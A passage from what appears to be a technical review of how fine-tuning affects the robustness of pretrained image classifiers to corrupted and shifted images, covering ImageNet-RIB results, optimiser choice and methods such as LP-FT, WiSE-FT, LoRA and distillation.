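A benchmark from 2024 does include corruptions, and it counts lost accuracy directly. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, introduced ImageNet-RIB, short for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark. It uses eight variants of ImageNet:

- ImageNet-V2, the newer test set.
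- ImageNet-A, 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 has trouble with them.
- ImageNet-R, 30,000 paintings, toys, origami figures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch, black-and-white drawings, 50 per class.
- ObjectNet, objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds.
- ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, which algorithms made from the ImageNet validation photographs.
- ImageNet-C.

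The researchers fine-tune a model on one variant and test it on the other seven, before and after. They repeat this until each variant has served once as the fine-tuning set. If $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the original model's accuracy on variant $j$, and $A_i^{(j)}$ its accuracy there after fine-tuning on variant $i$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{mRI} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathrm{RI}_i$$

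RI stands for robustness improvement, although it is often negative, and mRI is its mean. Both are in percentage points of accuracy.

In the main experiment, every model had already been pretrained on a dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Hwang and colleagues trained each model for ten more epochs on each variant, updating all the weights with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate of 0.001.

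The table shows the results for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. AugReg is a training recipe that uses strong augmentation and regularisation. The averages cover all eight variants, and the last column is the starting accuracy plus the change.

| Pretraining data | Images | Average before | Change (mRI) | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K with AugReg | 1.28 million | 42.7% | +1.3 | 44.0% |
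| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 50.1% | −0.1 | 50.0% |
| ImageNet-21K with AugReg | 14 million | 57.8% | −5.5 | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 60.6% | −38.0 | 22.6% |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 61.5% | −38.1 | 23.4% |

The two models pretrained on captioned web images were the most robust before fine-tuning but far less robust than the others afterward. Chance explains little of this, because repeating the runs with different random seeds for three of the models tested changed the results by at most about 0.1 points.

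Among the models trained only on ImageNet collections, more data still helped. The ImageNet-21K model with AugReg lost more robustness than the ImageNet-1K model but scored eight points higher after fine-tuning. The Swin models of 2022 were also more robust after fine-tuning when pretrained on the larger ImageNet.

The ImageNet-1K model's small average gain of 1.3 points is doubtful. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing are all made from the same validation photographs. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-C raised this model's accuracy from 66.2 to 92.2 per cent on the cartoons and from 39.1 to 70.2 per cent on the drawings, but lowered it on all five other variants. Hwang and colleagues credit the diversity of the corruptions. A simpler explanation is that the model had been trained on the same pictures with their labels, since after fine-tuning it classified 99.8 per cent of the clean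 validation photographs correctly. Without the cartoon and drawing results, the average gain shrinks to about 0.2 points.

### The results for ImageNet-C

An average over eight variants mostly reflects performance on drawings, renditions and odd photographs, so the next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C alone, averaged over its fifteen corruptions and five severities. The third column averages the results after fine-tuning on each of the other seven variants. The last column comes from a separate run in which Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned on the clean ImageNet validation set.

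| Pretraining data | Before | After the seven other variants | After the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K with AugReg | 56.0% | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet-21K with AugReg | 66.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| LAION-2B | 63.0% | about 19% | 41.8% |

The ImageNet-1K model lost about two points on corrupted images, even though its overall score rose. The LAION-2B model lost 44 points, and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A it classified only 8.5 per cent of corrupted images correctly. Much of this damage was general forgetting, since the model's accuracy on the clean validation set also fell by an average of 28.5 points, from 85.5 per cent, over the eight fine-tuning runs.

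The validation run is closer to normal practice because it uses ordinary photographs of all 1,000 classes. The ImageNet-1K model gained 3.5 points on ImageNet-C, and the LAION-2B model lost 21.2. The gain is hard to interpret because the test images are corrupted copies of the photographs the model had just trained on. This overlap also makes the LAION-2B model's loss more striking, since it labelled 99.9 per cent of the clean photographs correctly but mislabelled more than half of their corrupted copies.

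Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet doesn't have to cause this collapse. A LAION-2B model of the same design, with no training on ImageNet, scored 43.0 per cent on ImageNet-C by matching images to class names. The version its developers had fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set scored 63.0 per cent. The collapse came in the second round of fine-tuning, which used a much smaller dataset and different settings.

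Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned four CLIP models on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 types of car, and then tested them on ImageNet again. Among these models, ViT-B/32 has the same overall size as ViT-B/16 but uses larger image patches.

| CLIP pretraining data | ImageNet before | ImageNet after | ImageNet-C before | ImageNet-C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-100M | 52.5% | 43.9% | 27.3% | 20.8% |
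| LAION-400M | 59.6% | 14.2% | 35.1% | 5.8% |
| OpenAI | 60.2% | 5.7% | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| LAION-2B | 66.6% | 6.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% |

After fine-tuning on cars, three of the models could barely classify ImageNet images, whether clean or corrupted. The share of clean accuracy kept under corruption also fell, from 62 per cent to 43 per cent for the LAION-2B model. The test did not include corrupted images of cars, however. A developer who wants a car classifier can accept one that no longer recognises dogs, but would need to know how accurate it is on corrupted car images.

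### Explanations that Hwang and colleagues tested

Starting scores do not fully explain how much each model lost. The ImageNet-21K model with AugReg started less than four points below the LAION-2B model but lost about a seventh as much.

Overfitting to the small fine-tuning sets is also a poor explanation for the loss of robustness. The ImageNet-21K model with AugReg learned those sets fastest and OpenAI's model slowest, yet OpenAI's model collapsed early in training. In another run, Hwang and colleagues applied the usual remedy for overfitting: they held back a fifth of each fine-tuning set and kept the model from the epoch with the best accuracy on it. The LAION-2B model's loss of robustness still grew slightly, to 40.4 points.

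**Image style** is probably not the cause, even though many of the variants are drawings or cartoons, because fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs in the validation set caused a collapse too. Missing classes are probably not the cause either. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so a model fine-tuned on them may stop predicting the other 800, but the validation set covers all 1,000.

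**The size of the fine-tuning set** is a better supported explanation. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on subsets of the ImageNet training images. Its accuracy on both clean and shifted images fell much further with small subsets than with large ones, and changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not remove the effect. With very few images per class, the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg also lost accuracy, though far less, while the ImageNet-1K model improved.

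The subset experiment is more reliable than the main benchmark, which appears to show the same thing but is again distorted by shared photographs. In the benchmark, the LAION-2B model lost 53.7 points after fine-tuning on the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, but only 12.9 after fine-tuning on the 3.75 million of ImageNet-C. Without the cartoons and drawings, the loss after ImageNet-C is about 27 points, close to the 29.0 that the model lost after fine-tuning on the 50,000 images of ImageNet-Cartoon.

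**Changes inside the network** were the last possible cause of the collapse that Hwang and colleagues tested. They compared each layer before and after fine-tuning using centred kernel alignment, which scores how closely two sets of features agree on which images resemble each other. Deep layers changed most in all the models. In the CLIP models, the early layers also changed a lot, and one layer in the sixth of the twelve transformer blocks stood out. Freezing that layer made the collapse worse, raising the LAION-2B model's robustness loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points. The layer's change was therefore evidently a symptom rather than the cause, and Hwang and colleagues say that the mechanism remains unclear.

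### Does more pretraining data make the loss worse?

Hwang and colleagues argue that the collapse grows with the amount of pretraining data. In the main table, the effect of data size can't be separated from the effect of the kind of training, because the two largest datasets are also the only ones with captions. They therefore compared CLIP models with each other. The first three rows below all show ViT-B/32 models that classify images by comparing them with class names.

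| CLIP model | Average before | Change (mRI) | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-100M | 38.6% | −7.3 | 31.3% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 42.6% | −23.8 | 18.8% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 48.7% | −33.0 | 15.7% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 53.5% | −37.4 | 16.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, LAION-2B | 57.2% | −16.9 | 40.3% |

The first three rows support the argument. They also show that training on captions alone does not cause the collapse, since the LAION-100M model learned from captions and lost little robustness. But these are published models whose training may have differed in more than the number of images.

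The last two rows show that the same collection can lead to very different losses. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, lost less than half as much as the transformer and ended 24 points ahead. CLIP versions of ResNet-50 trained on 12 and 15 million images lost only 7.1 and 2.6 points, but they had little room to fall because they started from averages of just 21.4 and 15.3 per cent.

### The optimiser changes the result

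All the robustness losses so far come from fine-tuning with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001. Hwang and colleagues chose these settings because they are standard for ImageNet classifiers. Researchers who fine-tune CLIP usually prefer the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate around 0.00001. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/16 experiment with those settings, most of the collapse disappeared.

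| Model | SGD, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.00001 | AdamW, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, already fine-tuned on ImageNet | −38.0 | −5.7 | −58.6 |
| LAION-2B, already fine-tuned on ImageNet | −38.1 | −4.8 | −56.1 |
| LAION-400M, classifying by class names | −32.5 | −2.2 | −49.2 |
| OpenAI, classifying by class names | −31.2 | −0.9 | −47.7 |
| LAION-2B, classifying by class names | −37.4 | −2.6 | −52.1 |

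With AdamW at the low learning rate, all five models reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on the images used for fine-tuning, so the milder loss does not mean that they learned less. At the high rate, AdamW caused severe losses in every model, including the ImageNet models, which lost 30.5 and 49.2 points. Poor fine-tuning settings can therefore do serious damage even to a model pretrained on ImageNet alone.

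Hwang and colleagues stress that the order survived, with the web-trained models still losing most. This is true of the models already fine-tuned on ImageNet, but the gap is now small. At the low rate, one ImageNet model gained 1.7 points and the other lost 2.2, while the CLIP models that classify by class names also lost about 2.2. The order of the final accuracies changed. Subtracting 4.8 from its starting average leaves the LAION-2B model at 56.7 per cent, more than ten points above the ImageNet-1K model and roughly level with ImageNet-21K with AugReg. Web-scale models therefore end up *less* robust than smaller ones only under one way of fine-tuning, which is not the way most people would use for CLIP.

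Lowering the learning rate while keeping SGD only delayed the forgetting. By the time the LAION-2B model had learned the fine-tuning images, it had again lost much more than the 5.5 points lost by the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg, so the optimiser itself must matter.

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, had already found a likely reason. For a weight $\theta$ with gradient $g$ and learning rate $\eta$, the two optimisers make roughly these updates:

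$$\text{SGD: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{AdamW: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of recent gradients and $v$ is a running average of their squares. (SGD usually has momentum too, and AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly.) Under SGD, a layer whose gradients are ten times larger moves ten times further, but AdamW's division removes most of that difference.

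Kumar and colleagues found that, in modern vision transformers and ConvNeXt, the first layer had much larger gradients than the other layers at the start of fine-tuning. SGD therefore changes the first layer too much, unless the learning rate is so low that the other layers change too little. The cause seems to be pretraining with AdamW and then fine-tuning with SGD. When they pretrained the same ResNet with each optimiser, only the AdamW version had large first-layer gradients, and it did worse on out-of-distribution images after fine-tuning with SGD.

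They compared the optimisers on five tasks in which the test images differ in kind from the training images. In one, the test images are satellite photographs from another region and period, and in another they are tissue slides from other hospitals. None of the five tasks tests common corruptions. They tried six learning rates for each method. The table shows average accuracy on these test images.

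| Model | SGD | AdamW | SGD with the first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.8% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 68.2% | 70.7% | 71.9% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 75.8% | 75.6% | 77.0% |

Freezing the first layer, which holds less than 1 per cent of the weights, closed the gap. SGD harmed the CLIP models most and the supervised transformer hardly at all, much as in ImageNet-RIB. These results also fit the unusually large changes that Hwang and colleagues saw in the early layers of their CLIP models. They froze a middle layer, but freezing the first would test this explanation better.

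First-layer gradients are probably only part of the explanation. The choice of optimiser made a difference of 8 points for CLIP ViT-B/16 in Kumar and colleagues' tests and more than 30 in ImageNet-RIB, where the fine-tuning differed in many other ways. The gradients also don't obviously explain why CLIP models pretrained on more images lost more robustness.

The same mismatch may help explain why Swin-T came last on CIFAR-10 in Yamada and Otani's experiment, where they fine-tuned it with SGD.

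### Models that learned without captions

Every backbone in ImageNet-RIB was pretrained on either ImageNet labels or web images with text, so none is purely self-supervised. DINOv3 was trained on about as many images as the LAION-2B models but without captions, so these results don't show whether the number of images or the lack of captions would determine how much robustness it would lose in fine-tuning.

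The DINO row in the last table is some evidence, though DINO learned from ImageNet alone and the tests did not include common corruptions. DINO lost 2.5 points with the wrong optimiser, far less than either CLIP model did. Most of Zhong and colleagues' contrastive networks kept a small advantage after full fine-tuning, but this adds little evidence because much of that test went beyond common corruptions.

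MAE's robustness before and after fine-tuning is hard to compare, because the score before fine-tuning depends partly on the classifier added to the backbone. If that classifier is a weak linear probe, fine-tuning could appear to add robustness that the backbone already had. A fairer test would fine-tune MAE, DINO and CLIP backbones of the same size on one task, tune the optimiser for each, and compare them on corrupted images from that task.

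## Methods that keep robustness through fine-tuning

The optimiser accounts for part of the damage that full fine-tuning does to a robust backbone. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) attribute the damage to the new task head instead. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten tests whose images differ in kind from the training images, such as photographs after training on sketches. Fine-tuning averaged 59.3 per cent accuracy on these out-of-distribution images, against 66.2 for linear probing, although it did better on ordinary test images, with 85.1 per cent against 82.9. None of the ten tests uses common corruptions.

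### How a new head distorts good features

Their argument uses a simplified network in which both parts are linear. The backbone is a matrix $B$ that turns an image $x$ into features $Bx$, and the head is a vector $v$, so the prediction is $v^\top Bx$. If the correct answer is $y$ and the loss is the squared error, the gradient for the backbone is

$$\nabla_B = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\; v\,x^\top$$

The bracketed term is the prediction error. A new task needs a new head, which normally starts from random values. The error is therefore large at first and causes large updates to the backbone, even if the backbone's features are already perfect.

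The factor $x^\top$ determines which features change. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training image, then $x^\top u = 0$ and the update leaves $Bu$ unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only along directions that occur in the new data. The head adjusts to the changed features, so it gives wrong answers for images that depend on the unchanged ones.

In an invented example, an image has two pixels, the correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the pretrained backbone computes $x_1 + x_2$. A head that multiplies by 2 is therefore correct for every image. Suppose the only training image is $(1, 0)$, with the answer 2. Linear probing learns the multiplier 2, which also gives the correct answer for the unseen image $(0, 1)$. Full fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of 0 and changes the head and the backbone together. With very small steps, it ends with a multiplier of 1.25 and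 a backbone that computes $1.6x_1 + x_2$. The model then outputs the correct answer for the training image, but outputs 1.25 instead of 2 for $(0, 1)$.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning), trains the head first with the backbone frozen, then updates both. In the example, the head would start fine-tuning at 2, so the error would be zero and the backbone would not move. Real features are imperfect, so some error remains and the backbone can still adapt, but the updates are smaller. LP-FT averaged 85.7 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images and 68.9 per cent on out-of-distribution ones, better than linear probing or fine-tuning alone.

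Kumar and colleagues proved that, in the linear model with perfect features, fine-tuning from a random head makes errors throughout training in directions the training data doesn't cover, while LP-FT makes none. Stopping early should therefore not help much. Even when they chose the stopping point using the out-of-distribution test images, an unfair advantage for fine-tuning, fine-tuning averaged 61.3 per cent accuracy, against 67.1 for linear probing.

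There is weaker evidence that uneven changes in the features cause the damage. In one test, the training and test images show different species from the same groups of animals. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar species by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar species by 0.0167. The familiar species' features moved more, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas in the linear model features outside the training directions don't move at all. LP-FT had a clearer effect, moving both sets of features roughly 18 times less than fine-tuning did.

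The argument also holds only when the features are good and the test images differ greatly from the training images. With a weaker backbone, an early version of MoCo, fine-tuning scored 71 per cent on the unfamiliar species, compared with 66 per cent for linear probing. Fine-tuning also beat linear probing by almost ten points on a new test set that closely imitates CIFAR-10.

The argument probably applies better to some common corruptions than to others. Noise adds fine random detail that is scarce in clean photographs, so it plausibly shifts images along directions that fine-tuning hardly affected. Blur mostly removes detail, and what remains lies along directions already present in clean images.

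### Mixing the old weights back in

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, let fine-tuning run its course and then undid part of it. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of each weight before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" combines the original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ as $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the fine-tuned model. The paper recommends $\alpha = 0.5$ when a developer knows nothing about the conditions of use. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original, and trying another $\alpha$ requires no new training.

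They fine-tuned a large CLIP transformer on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted versions of ImageNet, again without common corruptions.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, classifying by class names | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Equal mix of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The mixed network beat both of the original networks on both measures. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts normally gives a network no better than guessing. Here, however, the two networks share a starting point. Wortsman and colleagues found that when they mixed the two networks' weights in any proportion, the resulting accuracy was at least as high as the average of the two networks' accuracies, weighted in the same proportion. They suggest that fine-tuning stays within a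 region of low error, but leave the exact shape of that region as an open problem.

They also studied the simpler case of fine-tuning only the head, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. The original model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet images, so the average tended to follow whichever model was more often right on that kind of image.

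Mixing also makes the choice of learning rate less risky. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but their accuracies on shifted images differed by up to 8 points, which a developer tuning on clean images would not notice. With WiSE-FT, even the learning rate that did worse on shifted images led to a good model.

Mixing the original model with the fine-tuned one is useful only if the original can already do the task. CLIP can classify using class names, but a purely self-supervised backbone has no classification head. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) therefore mixes the network after linear probing with the same network after LP-FT.

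An average of more than two models is called a model soup. In ImageNet-RIB, Hwang and colleagues tested a soup that combines equal shares of the original model, the fully fine-tuned model and two versions fine-tuned with penalties on forgetting.

### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

One of those penalties, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), discourages changes to weights that mattered before:

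$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps important weights close to their old values while letting the rest move freely.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) allows any change to the weights but penalises changes in the outputs. A copy of the original model processes each new training image, and the training loss increases as the fine-tuned model's predictions move away from the copy's. LwF needs no pretraining images, but it constrains the model's outputs only on the new images.

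Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction $PQ$ that is added to a weight matrix $W$, where $P$ has only a few columns and $Q$ only a few rows. Hwang and colleagues used eight columns and eight rows in the attention layers of their transformers. For ViT-B/16, this reduces the number of adjustable weights per matrix from about 590,000 to about 12,000.

### The methods compared on ImageNet-RIB

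Hwang and colleagues ran all these methods on ImageNet-RIB. The table gives the mRI, in points, for three versions of ViT-B/16. The last column gives the LAION-2B model's score on the images it was fine-tuned on, averaged over the five variants that are not algorithmic copies of the ImageNet validation photographs. The original model scored 58.5 per cent on those five variants.

| Method | ImageNet-1K with AugReg | ImageNet-21K with AugReg | LAION-2B | LAION-2B: accuracy on fine-tuning images |
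|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 | 99.6% |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | 81.7% |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | 68.1% |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 | 78.7% |
| LwF | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 | 99.5% |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 | 99.6% |
| WiSE-FT, equal mix | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 | 75.1% |
| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 | 80.2% |

For the LAION-2B model, linear probing is clearly the best choice. It lost the least robustness and, of the five methods that limited this loss, learned the new images best. The backbone stayed fixed, so the small loss must have come from the head, perhaps because some variants cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes. LwF and LP-FT learned the new images almost perfectly but lost nearly as much robustness as ordinary fine-tuning.

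LP-FT's failure here is consistent with its success in Kumar and colleagues' tests. Every model in this table already had a trained ImageNet head, and all the variants use ImageNet classes, so there was no random head to repair. The result also shows that a bad head can't be the main cause of the collapse in ImageNet-RIB.

WiSE-FT did worse than its reputation suggests. It lost 21.6 points, whereas choosing at random between the original and the fully fine-tuned model for each image would lose about 19, half of the 38.1 points lost by full fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, the original model scored 41.5 per cent and the fine-tuned one 100, but an equal mix of their weights scored only 46.5. The pattern that Wortsman and colleagues observed clearly did not hold here, probably because fine-tuning moved the weights too far for the midpoint to work well.

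A mix with 90 per cent of the original weights reduced the loss to 2.4 points. Hwang and colleagues found that share by searching on the test results, so they don't treat the figure as a fair comparison, and a model so close to the original may have learned little from the new images. (They use $\alpha$ for the share of the original model, the opposite of Wortsman and colleagues' definition.)

The LoRA figures obscure some failed runs. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet-21K model on ImageNet-C with LoRA, its accuracy on those images fell from 66.5 to below 20 per cent, and it lost 27.4 points on the other variants. In the other seven runs it gained an average of about 1.5 points. LoRA did far worse on CLIP models that classify by class names. The LAION-2B version lost 52.5 of its 53.5 points, more than it lost under full fine-tuning. Updating few weights evidently does not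 guarantee robustness when the training settings are wrong.

All these results come from the SGD settings that suit CLIP models poorly. With AdamW at a low learning rate, plain full fine-tuning caused only a small loss of robustness, and the model learned the new images almost perfectly. No method in the table achieves both for the LAION-2B model. Hwang and colleagues did not repeat the other methods with AdamW, so the ranking for CLIP under sensible settings is unknown.

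### Why the ranking changes for ImageNet models

For the ImageNet-1K model, the model soup and WiSE-FT ranked highest and linear probing lowest. Ordinary fine-tuning improved this model's accuracy on the other variants, so training on the new images was useful. Linear probing and LoRA gained little from these images because they hardly changed the backbone. WiSE-FT and the soup kept part of the benefit of fine-tuning and limited forgetting. Nearly every change harmed the LAION-2B model, and the methods that changed it least performed best.

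Starting accuracy also matters, because the ImageNet-1K model was much less accurate before fine-tuning and had more to learn from drawings and unusual photographs. Some of its gains may again come from images shared between datasets. With WiSE-FT, it gained 7.5 points after fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, which shares images with ImageNet-Sketch, but only 0.7 after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A.

Linear probing can reduce robustness more than full fine-tuning does. It lowered the robustness of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet by 11.2 points, twice as much as full fine-tuning, while WiSE-FT raised it by 1.2. Most of the loss from linear probing came from two runs, on sketches and on algorithmic drawings, with losses of about 36 points each. This may be because ResNets normalise their activations using running averages, which can drift towards the statistics of drawings even when the weights are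 frozen.

These averages cover all eight variants, so they don't show which method best preserves robustness to fog or noise in particular.

### Protecting the early layers during pretraining

Ordinary training may instead have already removed robustness before fine-tuning begins, as Yang and colleagues argue in their August 2026 study, which resets a network's early layers.

One experiment trained linear classifiers on the features of individual ResNet-50 layers. AugMix and two other training recipes narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy in the deep layers but barely changed it in the early ones. A second experiment used centred kernel alignment to compare a ResNet-18's features for clean and corrupted images throughout training. In the early layers, the similarity was highest near the start and declined as training went on, more steeply for severe corruptions. In the deep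 layers, it fluctuated without a clear decline. An estimate of how much information the corrupted features retained about the clean ones showed the same difference between early and deep layers.

To test whether the early state matters, Yang and colleagues froze the early layers as they were at different points in training and retrained the rest of the network. Perturbing the input images changed the loss less when the frozen layers came from the start of training than when they came from later.

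They derived two interventions from this:

- **Freezing** trains the whole network normally for a few epochs and then stops updating the early layers.
- **Rewinding** saves a copy of the early layers, puts it back some epochs later and from then on updates those layers at a very low learning rate.

Freezing and rewinding both let the deep layers train normally. On ImageNet-C, freezing raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 39.2 to 42.5 per cent, and rewinding raised it to 43.1. SAM, a method for reaching flat regions of the loss, raised it to only 39.8.

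The timing experiments cast some doubt on the explanation. Yang and colleagues froze the early layers at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and robustness declined slightly the later they froze them. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights. If this works at least as well as freezing later, the benefit is unlikely to come from robust features that the layers learn early in training. It more likely comes from preventing them from specialising in the fine detail of clean images.

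They then used backbones trained this way for detection and segmentation. Each cell shows the score without and with the intervention, measured in AP for detection and mean intersection-over-union for segmentation.

| Model and dataset | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.6 → 37.0 | 17.5 → 17.9 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 39.8 → 37.9 | 19.9 → 24.3 |
| DeepLabv3+, ADE20K | 42.1 → 41.0 | 21.3 → 22.0 |
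| GCNet, ADE20K | 40.3 → 39.0 | 19.9 → 20.7 |
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 78.6 → 78.3 | 36.2 → 39.9 |
| GCNet, Cityscapes | 76.8 → 76.8 | 33.1 → 36.2 |

Every score on corrupted images rose, but in three of the six rows it rose by less than a point, and the score on clean images fell by more than that gain. YOLOv5 and the two networks for street scenes benefited much more. In real fog, rain, snow and darkness, the average gains were only 0.1 points for DeepLabv3+ and 0.7 for GCNet, and both networks got slightly worse in rain.

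Yang and colleagues tested freezing and rewinding while training the backbone from random weights, but not while fine-tuning a pretrained model. The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from the optimiser study, in which freezing the first layer helped CLIP models on shifted images. That study did not include common corruptions.

### Learning from a teacher that sees clean images

To make a backbone robust by distillation, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, start with two copies of a DINO transformer. The frozen teacher receives a clean image, and the student receives a distorted version of it. The student learns to produce the features that the teacher finds in the clean image:

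$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} + 50\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two embeddings of the whole image. The second is the average squared distance between the features of corresponding patches. The third compares which patches each network attends to in its last layer, and it has a large weight because its values are small. None of the terms requires labels. The whole-image term provides most of the benefit. Used alone, it gave 84.1 per cent accuracy under strong noise after fine-tuning, compared with 84.6 for the full loss.

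Alexis and colleagues distilled a student on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it with labels on other datasets. The distortions were severe, and one blanked out 90 per cent of the pixels. The table compares the student with the same DINO network fine-tuned directly on the distorted images.

| Dataset and distortion | Direct fine-tuning | Distillation, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
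| CIFAR-10, strong blur | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| STL-10, strong blur | 86.2% | 90.4% |
| STL-10, strong noise | 80.0% | 92.1% |
| STL-10, 90% of pixels missing | 69.5% | 91.0% |
| Tissue slides, strong blur | 59.7% | 74.8% |
| Tissue slides, strong noise | 55.9% | 65.2% |

Part of this gain may come from training on more distorted images. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, while the student had already been trained on distorted versions of about 130,000 others. On CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many training images, the gain under blur was only 1.1 points. An older distillation method based on CLIP gives the student similar training on distorted images, and the new method beat it on all five transfer datasets. But the older method also used a different backbone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the new loss.

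Alexis and colleagues used the same type of distortion for distillation, fine-tuning and testing, and trained a separate network for each type, so they did not test unseen types of corruption. When they made the distortions stronger than in training, the student still outperformed direct fine-tuning, but the type of distortion was the same. The method therefore suits a camera with a known, constant fault better than one whose images are affected by different corruptions over time, such as fog and noise.

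### Copying how a robust network groups images

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, reverse the arrangement. Their teacher has learned to withstand corruptions, while the student sees only clean images. The two networks can have different architectures and different classes, so the student can't copy the teacher's outputs. It copies instead which images the teacher treats as similar. For a batch of images, let $u$ be the teacher's features and $v$ the student's. The loss is

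$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(u,v)\big)$$

where CKA is centred kernel alignment again and $\alpha$ balances the student's own task against the imitation.

The teachers were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, and the students on clean images from a harder dataset, either CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes). The test used clean images and four corruptions absent from the teacher's training: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The table averages accuracy over three architectures. Linear probing, fine-tuning and LP-FT start from the robust teacher's backbone. "Hints" trains the student to match the teacher's feature values rather than its similarities.

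| Method | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 52.6% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Linear probing | 17.3% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 53.0% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| LP-FT | 50.5% | 19.6% | 24.0% |
| Hints | 52.9% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| LwF | 54.9% | 22.3% | 24.6% |
| BIRD | 57.1% | 24.3% | 25.7% |

Linear probing, the safest option for CLIP, failed badly when the backbone had learned only the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The backbone's features were robust but could not separate 100 or 200 classes. LP-FT helped only with the backbone trained on the more varied CIFAR-100, which is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' condition that the pretrained features must be good. Full fine-tuning gave almost the same results as a network without any robust pretraining.

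BIRD came first in every comparison, although its lead over the next best method ranged from almost nothing to 2.8 points. In the transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, it closed about a third of the gap to the upper limit, a student trained directly on corrupted images. That was twice as much as LwF. A compact teacher trained on CIFAR-10 also made a student 25 times its size more robust.

The four test corruptions are ImageNet-C's development corruptions, which closely resemble the main fifteen, so they are only partly new. A teacher trained on Gaussian and shot noise, for example, has in effect been trained for speckle noise too. But the student was never trained on corrupted images, so any robustness it gained beyond what ordinary training provides must have come through the teacher. Pogoncheff and Beyeler did not test the student on corruptions as unfamiliar as those in ImageNet-C-bar.

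## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

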